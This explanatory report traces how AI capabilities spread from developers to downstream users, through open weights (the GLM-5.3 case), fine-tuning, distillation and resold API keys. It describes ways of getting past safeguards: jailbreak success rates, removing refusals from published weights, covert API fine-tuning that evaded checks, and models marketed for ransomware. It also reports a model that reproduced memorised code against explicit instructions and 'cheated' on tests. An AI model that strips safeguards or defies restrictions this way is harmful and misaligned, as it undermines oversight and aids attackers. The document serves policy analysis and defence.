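# How AI capabilities spread from developers to everyone downstream, and the case for acting at the developer stage

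## Who handles an AI model, and what each party can control

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many different tasks, such as writing text or producing software. Most people who use one never deal with its developer, the organisation that trained the original model. A cloud company may run the model on its servers, another firm may adapt it to legal or medical work, and a third may build it into the product that customers use. This sequence of parties, from training to final use, is the AI value chain. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model that someone else trained, and a deployer is an organisation that puts a model, or a product built on it, to use.

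Scholars divide the chain into different roles, and statutes have their own definitions. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) counts six roles because it also includes suppliers of data and suppliers of chips and data centres. The most important division for who can control what is between the party that trained the model and everyone who received it later.

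One chain from 2026 includes most of these roles. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained a model called Kimi K2.5 and let anyone download it. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, the arrangement ran through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others. Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Moonshot employees found the connection by examining Composer 2.

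### Inside the developer

A model like Kimi K2.5 is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections differ in strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network produces useful output. The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and change it.

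The developer's staff and contractors first collect text, images and other material, delete duplicates, and filter out some of what they do not want the model to learn. The developer then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it picks up a broad base of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why the world has few leading developers and many modifiers.

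Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final adjustments, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than those adjustments, with more code, mathematics and worked instructions in the training data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as strengthening chosen abilities (mathematics, coding, reasoning, the handling of long documents) without losing the general ones. Mid-training therefore gives developers a second chance to decide what the model becomes good at.

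Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on a much smaller dataset. Developers also reward outputs that human raters prefer or, in areas such as mathematics, answers that a program verifies as correct. They usually train the model to refuse harmful requests as well. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and some give outside auditors access before release. Until release, the developer alone decides who can access the model, unless someone has stolen the weights.

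### Handing the model over

The developer next chooses how much access to give. It can keep the model to itself, or let people use it only inside one application, as Midjourney does with its image generator. It can also sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers while the weights stay on computers that the developer or a licensed host controls. Some developers sell fine-tuning in the same way. The customer supplies examples and can use the altered model, but never holds its weights. In all of these cases, the model is closed-weight.

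An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models without the training code and attached restrictive licence conditions. Open weights let researchers study the model directly, and let groups that could never afford pretraining adapt it to a neglected language. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never reach an outside company. For the same reason, the developer cannot see what others do with the model.

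Other parties often modify a model after its developer releases it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. Meditron, for example, is a version of Llama fine-tuned for medicine. Some modifications are much larger. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. The term "downstream modifier" therefore covers both a student with a rented chip and a company that uses more computing power for training than the original developer did. Williams and colleagues also count changes that leave the weights alone, such as connecting a model to a web browser or writing software that lets it work through long tasks by itself.

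Hosting takes two forms. Sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, offer weights for download, while cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure run models for paying customers. Some companies, including Hugging Face, do both. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a cloud customer has a contract with the cloud company but often has none with the developer. A customer may also fine-tune a model on one cloud and then move the fine-tuned model to another cloud or to its own servers.

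The last stages are deployment and use. Users rarely interact with a model alone. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several OpenAI models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Microsoft's Copilot has also run on OpenAI's GPT models, but Microsoft, which is responsible for the product, did not train those models and may lack full information about how they were developed.

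### What a model can do and what it will do

When a model declines to tell a user how to acquire a chemical weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to withhold that knowledge. The user sees much the same reply in both cases, but the two models pose very different risks once someone else can alter them.

A capability is something a model can do, even if it normally refuses. Willingness is how likely the model is to use a capability when someone asks. Researchers call this "propensity", and neither word implies that the model wants anything. A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a capability. Most safeguards reduce willingness or restrict access but leave the capability unchanged.

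Safeguards also sit in different places. A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets the refusals too. A filter that screens requests and answers is separate software on the host's machines, so someone who downloads the weights has no filter unless they install one. Account bans work only when people use the model through accounts.

Even trained refusals, the one safeguard that automatically stays with a model when it is passed on, are fragile. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid them at relatively low cost and kept most of the model's capabilities. In another experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened the refusals.

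A model's capabilities can also grow after the developer hands it over. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others of techniques that people apply to finished models, such as giving them tools or having them choose among several candidate answers. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. A developer's tests before release may therefore understate what the model can do once other people have improved it. Developers may not always want to leave out a worrying capability, because many are dual-use. For example, knowledge of software flaws helps engineers repair them as well as helping intruders exploit them.

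### Who holds which power

In April 2024 the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the resulting paper by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, sorts safety measures by the party best placed to carry them out. The table below does the same for five basic powers.

| Party | Change the original training data | Retrain the model | Monitor use | Ban a user | Withdraw the model |
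|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, among staff and testers | Yes | Yes |
| Developer selling API access | Only by training a new version | Yes, for all customers at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer that has published the weights | Only by training a new version | Its own copy only | Only on its own service | Only from its own service | No |
| Site offering downloads | No | Its own copy only | Sees downloads, not use | Can close an account | Can remove its own listing |
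| Host running the model for customers | No | Its own copy, if the licence allows | Yes, on its servers | Yes, from its service | From its own service |
| Modifier holding the weights | No, only the data it adds | Yes | Only if it runs the model for others | Only if it runs the model for others | Its own version, until it shares it |
| Modifier working through an API | No, only the data it adds | Within the developer's limits | Among its own customers | Among its own customers | Its own product |
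| Deployer | No | Only if it is also a modifier | Within its product | From its product | Its own product |

An ordinary user of a hosted service has none of these powers, but a user with a downloaded copy has the same powers as a modifier.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use the copies, shut anyone out, recall the model, or repair the copies people already have. A developer that offers its model through an API can correct a flaw on its own servers, and every customer gets the correction. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies that build on the old version inherit its flaws. Download sites can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but determined ones will look for a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere.

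Companies that host open-weight models can restore some of the lost oversight. Srikumar and colleagues observe that a host running such a model for customers can monitor and restrict their use, much as an application provider can. But that control covers only the people who choose to use that host.

A company that sells access through an API keeps all the powers in the second row, but it may not use them well. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, and the service's checks missed it. A company that later notices such a change can still close the account and switch off the altered model, which it can't do to a copy on a user's own computer.

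### Branches and loops

A straight line from developer to user is a simplification, because one company can fill several roles. OpenAI trains models, runs ChatGPT and operates a store for applications built on it. Cursor both modifies and deploys models. When a single firm does everything, it is easier to tell who is responsible, but Srikumar and colleagues add that outsiders then see less of what the firm does.

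Chains also branch, because people modify models that are themselves modifications. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the simplest case as a tree, with the pretrained model as the root and every other model fine-tuned from exactly one parent. But in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found many that had more than one parent because people had made them by merging several models.

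One family of models descends from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 147 members over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were versions that people had compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen had descendants, and the rest of the family came from those two.

Laufer and colleagues found that when models are modified to make new ones, licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the original model's conditions, and documentation gets shorter. A developer's licence may therefore fail to govern later use, because modifiers do not always pass on its terms.

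Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models on its site and found that unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. The company later counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Constellation Research. The number of Qwen derivatives grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day over the first seven months of 2026.

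Loops arise when one model's output becomes training data for another. Hopkins and colleagues regard these loops as increasingly common and very hard to trace, since generated text seldom reveals which model produced it. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, add a further complication. Schnurr describes arrangements in which several agents, each running on its own model, work together and as a group behave in ways that no one would find by examining the models separately.

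The case for acting at the developer stage starts from this structure. Its central claim is that measures a developer takes before the first handover reach every later copy of the model, while later measures work only where each holder repeats them.

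## Spread through published weights

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a language model that writes software and works through long tasks by itself. Z.ai planned to let anyone download the weights, as it had with earlier models, but it held them back for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted more time to test it. Companies, government institutes and journalists have since examined GLM-5.3 and the altered versions that others made from it, so the case shows in some detail what happens to a dangerous capability after publication.

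### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model it had already used for GLM-5.2, rather than pretraining a new one. In the model card, the description that accompanies the download, the company writes that "every gain comes from post-training." DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that the model attempted tasks in simulated workspaces, a separate AI grader scored the attempts, and training reinforced what scored well. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. It deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

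An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Z.ai set out to make its model better at finding flaws, but the model's ability to write exploits improved far more. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The table compares Z.ai's results with those for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use.

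| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in code and confirm that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Develop exploits for 41 real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack tasks as possible, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 247 |

ExploitBench gives a model credit for partly completing an attack, so its score is not the share of attacks that worked. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests. But when the US and UK AI safety institutes evaluated it in July, it did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% therefore shows a large advance on its predecessor, but does not show that it can complete half the attacks.

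Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen of Reuters (2026) reported that Z.ai planned to give a select group of launch partners access first, while it finished its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. The business site KrASIA added that Z.ai would initially limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to partners and verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

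Z.ai said it protects the model with software that screens risky requests, software that monitors the model as it works, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and anyone can use the model's capabilities without verification. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

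Z.ai defended publishing anyway, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai worked with Tsinghua University, Nankai University and several Chinese security firms to test the model on real software, and they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high severity, while Axios describes them as high to critical. Z.ai also had a commercial interest in staying open. KrASIA reported that Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January stock market listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention.

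In late August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version of GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on the same terms, which it advertised as having "no regional limits", as the research firm SemiAnalysis noted. The full GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, was also public by early September.

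### What outside testers found

Anthropic published the most critical study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), on 29 September. It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known web browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, chance could easily explain the gap of six. Because the flaws were already known, the result is most relevant to the danger facing people who have not installed the latest updates.

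The researchers also simulated attacks, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Part of the difference is probably that Anthropic screens requests on its own servers, while a downloaded model has no such screening, though the reason matters little to someone choosing a tool for an attack.

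Anthropic is a commercial rival of Z.ai, and a finding that open-weight models are dangerous benefits companies that sell closed ones. The same caution applies to a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wrote three days after the launch that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Results from bodies that sell no models therefore carry extra weight. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced models, had judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6. On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超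 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This result agrees with Z.ai's own figures.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks instead of single exploits. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular ran the officially released weights through 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each one, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. It completed three of the scenarios at least once and never completed the other ten. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

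Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about scores for finding flaws. In another test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code memorized from training. Spotting changes to a memorized program is much easier than finding a flaw that nobody knows about. Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Memorization cannot explain the flaws that Z.ai and its partners reported in real software, but it makes benchmark scores a poor guide to how many more the model would find.

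None of these tests shows how much harm the release has caused. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. By 30 October, after a wave of newly disclosed flaws, he was less sure and published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence of little harm than it would be for a closed model. A company that hosts a model has a record of the requests, but if someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own computer, investigators may never learn which model helped to cause the damage.

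### Following the copies

Published weights first spread through downloads. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in one month. The number of users could be higher or lower, because an automated system may fetch the same files many times and a single download can supply an entire company. Z.ai can see the total but not what anyone does with the files. It could have required people to register before downloading, but it would have learned only about the first recipients, not about anyone they passed the files to.

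Next, people convert the model for other machines. The full version needs expensive hardware, so users compress it by storing each weight less precisely, which developers call quantisation. The GLM-5.3 page listed 37 such versions. One was *GLM 5.3 GGUF*, which offers converted files and a guide to running them. It comes from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models. This work is ordinary and useful, and the MIT licence allows it where it applies. But each conversion puts another complete copy under someone else's control, so Unsloth's would still be available if Z.ai deleted its own listing.

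Individuals can run the smaller Flash version without converting it. The programmer jyn (2026) estimated in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that the necessary hardware costs between $5,000 and $15,000. That is too much to spend out of casual curiosity, but a criminal group or a small security firm could easily afford it.

Other holders train the model further. The GLM-5.3 page listed only three fine-tuned versions, but such lists depend on what uploaders declare and leave out versions that people keep private. Z.ai has no way to find out that a company has fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on its own documents, and the company has no reason to tell it.

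Fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Williams and colleagues give an example in which harmless training data weakened refusals. This can happen because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce the refusals. Suppose a law firm has a model fine-tuned on contracts and their summaries. Every example rewards a helpful answer and none rewards a refusal, so nothing in the training preserves the refusals. The firm then checks whether the summaries are good, but probably not whether the model will now help with malware, because it never planned to ask for that. If the firm knows to do so, it can repeat the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning and restore the lost safeguards. Irregular advises organisations adopting such models to test how reliably the models follow restrictions before giving them more access or autonomy.

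Some people remove the safeguards on purpose, which is cheap and can be very quick. jyn found that by 4 September, about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, another group had published a version without refusals. Its makers reported that it refused none of the requests in a standard set covering cybercrime, biological weapons and other illegal acts. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one of Anthropic's tests after the researchers removed its restrictions.

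Once one person removes a published model's safeguards and shares the result, anyone can download the altered model, and the skill or money that removal takes no longer protects anybody. Tamper resistance, the amount of modification a safeguard can withstand, therefore has to be high enough to stop the most capable person willing to share the altered model, not just an average user.

Finally, someone runs the model privately, perhaps on a computer with no internet connection. Neither Z.ai nor any hosting site can see whether they are using the model to repair a hospital's network or to break into it.

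### Altered models on hosting platforms

People who alter models often distribute them through a website. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 one such site, Hugging Face, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The tags don't indicate how capable a model is, and a weak model adds little danger even without refusals. But the count also omits altered models whose uploaders described them more discreetly.

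Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear how the policy applies to a model that will answer anything. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including a second version of GLM-5.3 without most of its safeguards. The uploader claimed that this version refused just 7.5% of harmful requests, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another group's version of GLM-5.3, which its page described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also remained available. Its creators said they had tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

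A platform that wants to be stricter can delete listings, close accounts, keep altered models out of its search results, or require downloaders to identify themselves. It can also run its own tests on popular uploads instead of relying on their descriptions. Automatic blocking works well for exact copies of a banned file but less well for modified ones, since even a small change to the weights produces a different file. The platform also has no power over copies that people have already downloaded, or over other sites willing to host them.

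Taking models down still has some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is a long way from distributing ready-made versions on a mass scale. How much a takedown helps depends on how many would-be attackers are too casual to look elsewhere.

The people who make altered models object to the assumption that their users are criminals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls the safeguards "censorship" and says that removing them only "turns a model into an answering machine". Security work gives this view some support, because a defender may need an exploit to test whether a flaw is dangerous, and that request looks much like an attacker's. Weidmann's argument is harder to apply to a model whose page advertises ransomware. Andrew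 Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how refusals work inside models, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow such models.

### Why publication is permanent

Some commercial programs contact their maker's server each time they start, and the maker can switch them off. Published weights can't be switched off this way because they are tables of numbers, and several free programs can use them to run the model without contacting anybody. A developer could write its own program with a remote off switch, but users would only have to load the weights into a different one.

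The law does not help much either. Under the MIT licence, Z.ai gives up almost every right it might want to enforce. A stricter licence could forbid harmful uses, and respectable companies would have good reason to comply. But against a criminal, the developer could only sue, and would first have to identify and find them, quite possibly in another country.

Publishing a safer version later doesn't solve the problem, because people who want the unsafe version can keep it. Owners of most defective products, such as cars with faulty brakes, want them repaired, but a person who downloaded GLM-5.3 to break into computers regards its weak safeguards as an advantage.

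The risk can also grow after publication, as people find better ways to use the model and the hardware to run it becomes cheaper. The tests Z.ai ran during its two-week delay could only show what testers could get from the model in August 2026. If someone finds a way to get much more from it in 2027, the company will not be able to withdraw the published weights.

The permanence of published weights is less worrying for cyber capabilities, because the danger depends on software flaws that defenders can fix. jyn argues that defenders have about a year to use AI models to find and repair the flaws that cheap open models could exploit. An old copy of GLM-5.3 will be less useful against software that defenders have already checked with a better model. A short delay before publication can therefore do lasting good if defenders use it to repair important programs, although two weeks is very little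 time to distribute updates to millions of machines. Permanence remains more worrying for knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed in the same way.

### What open weights offer

Users of open-weight models benefit from the same lack of outside control. A hospital can keep its records private and go on using a version it has tested, without worrying that the supplier will change or discontinue it. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model. Much of what is publicly known about GLM-5.3's weaknesses comes from outsiders who needed no permission from Z.ai to look for them.

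Open models are also often cheaper. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading closed models with similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3's average cost at $0.68 per task on a broad set of tests, against $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly higher. Low prices help attackers, but most users are not attackers, and price may determine whether a small organisation uses a capable model at all.

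Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders. The best example of defensive use comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company wanted an AI model to help investigate, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, Axios reports, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards had failed to distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Companies that sell closed models could avoid some of these failures by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but a small team in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for that access.

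The argument for open models is also political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, considers preventing extreme concentrations of power the clearest reason to support them, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If a handful of companies control the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to produce more open models, while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Both have money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones and has moved to buy Hugging Face.

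## Spread without published weights: distillation, resold access, theft and independent rediscovery

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or licensed hosts control. Unlike GLM-5.3, these models can't be downloaded, but their capabilities still spread. A competitor can train its own model on their answers, an account holder can sell access to people the developer would have turned away, and an intruder can steal the weights. Another company can also reach the same capability through its own research. The usefulness of a safeguard in the original model depends on how much of that model the new user ends up with.

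### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the same abilities. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The leading American companies forbid customers from building competing models this way, but any customer with ordinary access can try.

A company can make its model better at repairing software by training it on a stronger model's answers, without access to the stronger model's weights. It might send 100,000 faulty programs to the stronger model (the teacher), run the repaired versions and discard those that still fail. It then pairs each remaining answer y with its request x and fine-tunes its own model (the student), adjusting the student's weights to reduce the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student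 would give answer y to request x. This quantity is about 4.6 for an answer with a probability of 1% and 0.7 for one with a probability of 50%, so reducing it makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers.

A teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, and training then reinforces the attempts that received high grades. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

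The student may gain the skill without the refusals because it learns only from the examples that the company collects. A company that wants coding skill has no reason to ask the teacher about nerve agents, so the data will contain few, if any, of the teacher's refusals, and the company can delete those along with the other failed answers. The company can still choose to train refusals into the student separately.

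Safeguards in the teacher model limit what the student model can copy directly. If the teacher refuses to write an exploit, or never learned how, its answers won't contain one. But the student can pick up general programming ability from harmless answers, and that ability is also useful for attacks.

Distillation costs little compared with original research. If each answer contains 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and a million tokens cost $15, sixteen million answers would cost $480,000. Long coding sessions would cost several times more, but developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation saves only part of the work, because the student's developer still has to pretrain a capable base model or start from someone else's.

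### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable R1 model had just startled the industry. DeepSeek later told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that it had trained R1's base model on web pages, which can include AI-generated text. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

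Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from the same month. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
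|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Work by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, and it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It also said that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

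If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is strong evidence that the companies collected outputs on a large scale. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the records behind them, and a count of exchanges does not show how much those exchanges improved the resulting models. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer.

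The White House took up the issue on 23 April 2026, when its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). But he also wrote that the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

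In June the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

The dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July, drew more of a response. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model at the time. Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3.

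Moonshot had denied similar rumours a day earlier. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's progress to an original architecture. After Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xian joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Xian's count leaves out three days in June when Fable 5 was available, before the US government made Anthropic withdraw it.

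Two or three weeks is much too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, so Fable 5 is very unlikely to be the main source of its abilities. But it is long enough for a last round of fine-tuning, particularly if a company already has accounts. The dates also don't help settle Anthropic's earlier allegation, which concerned older Claude models.

胡 (2026), in *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, argues that copying could never produce results as good as K3's, citing the new ways of building the network described in Moonshot's technical report. But a company can design its own network and still train it on answers from another company's model. It is more persuasive that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a rival who criticised K3's open release, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance, as 李 reports.

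Some of the experts quoted by Shen object to the word "theft" as well, since nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Using fraudulent accounts would still breach the developer's terms of service. Chinese developers probably collected a great deal of output from American models and gained something from it, but the evidence does not show that models such as K3 are mainly copies.

### What developers can do about distillation

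A request made for distillation can look ordinary, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. Anthropic therefore uses software that looks for patterns across accounts. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types that fraudsters had exploited most.

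Developers can detect more if they share what they know, because a company that loses its accounts with one may move to another. Some already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law limits how much they share.

A developer can also reveal less by capping the number of requests from each account or showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. These limits are imperfect, and they inconvenience honest customers, who may want the reasoning to check an answer. Anthropic says, for example, that DeepSeek got past hidden reasoning by having Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic is also working on ways to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which is difficult because clear, correct answers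 are usually good training material.

None of these measures affects a student model that already exists. If its developer publishes the weights, other companies can build on its skills without querying the teacher model. Just Security describes this second stage of spread within China and notes that sanctions on the original distillers would not easily reach it.

### Resold and shared access

Customers can also pass on access to the original model. Software connects to an API with a key, a long password that identifies the account to bill. Criminals steal these keys, and resellers open accounts under false names and charge others for access. Buyers can use the model's full capability while the account lasts, without ever holding the weights.

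*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security firm Bitsight on 16 underground forums. One seller offered a tool called MONST3R-AI, which uses stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API keys to look for weaknesses in other people's systems at the key owners' expense. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

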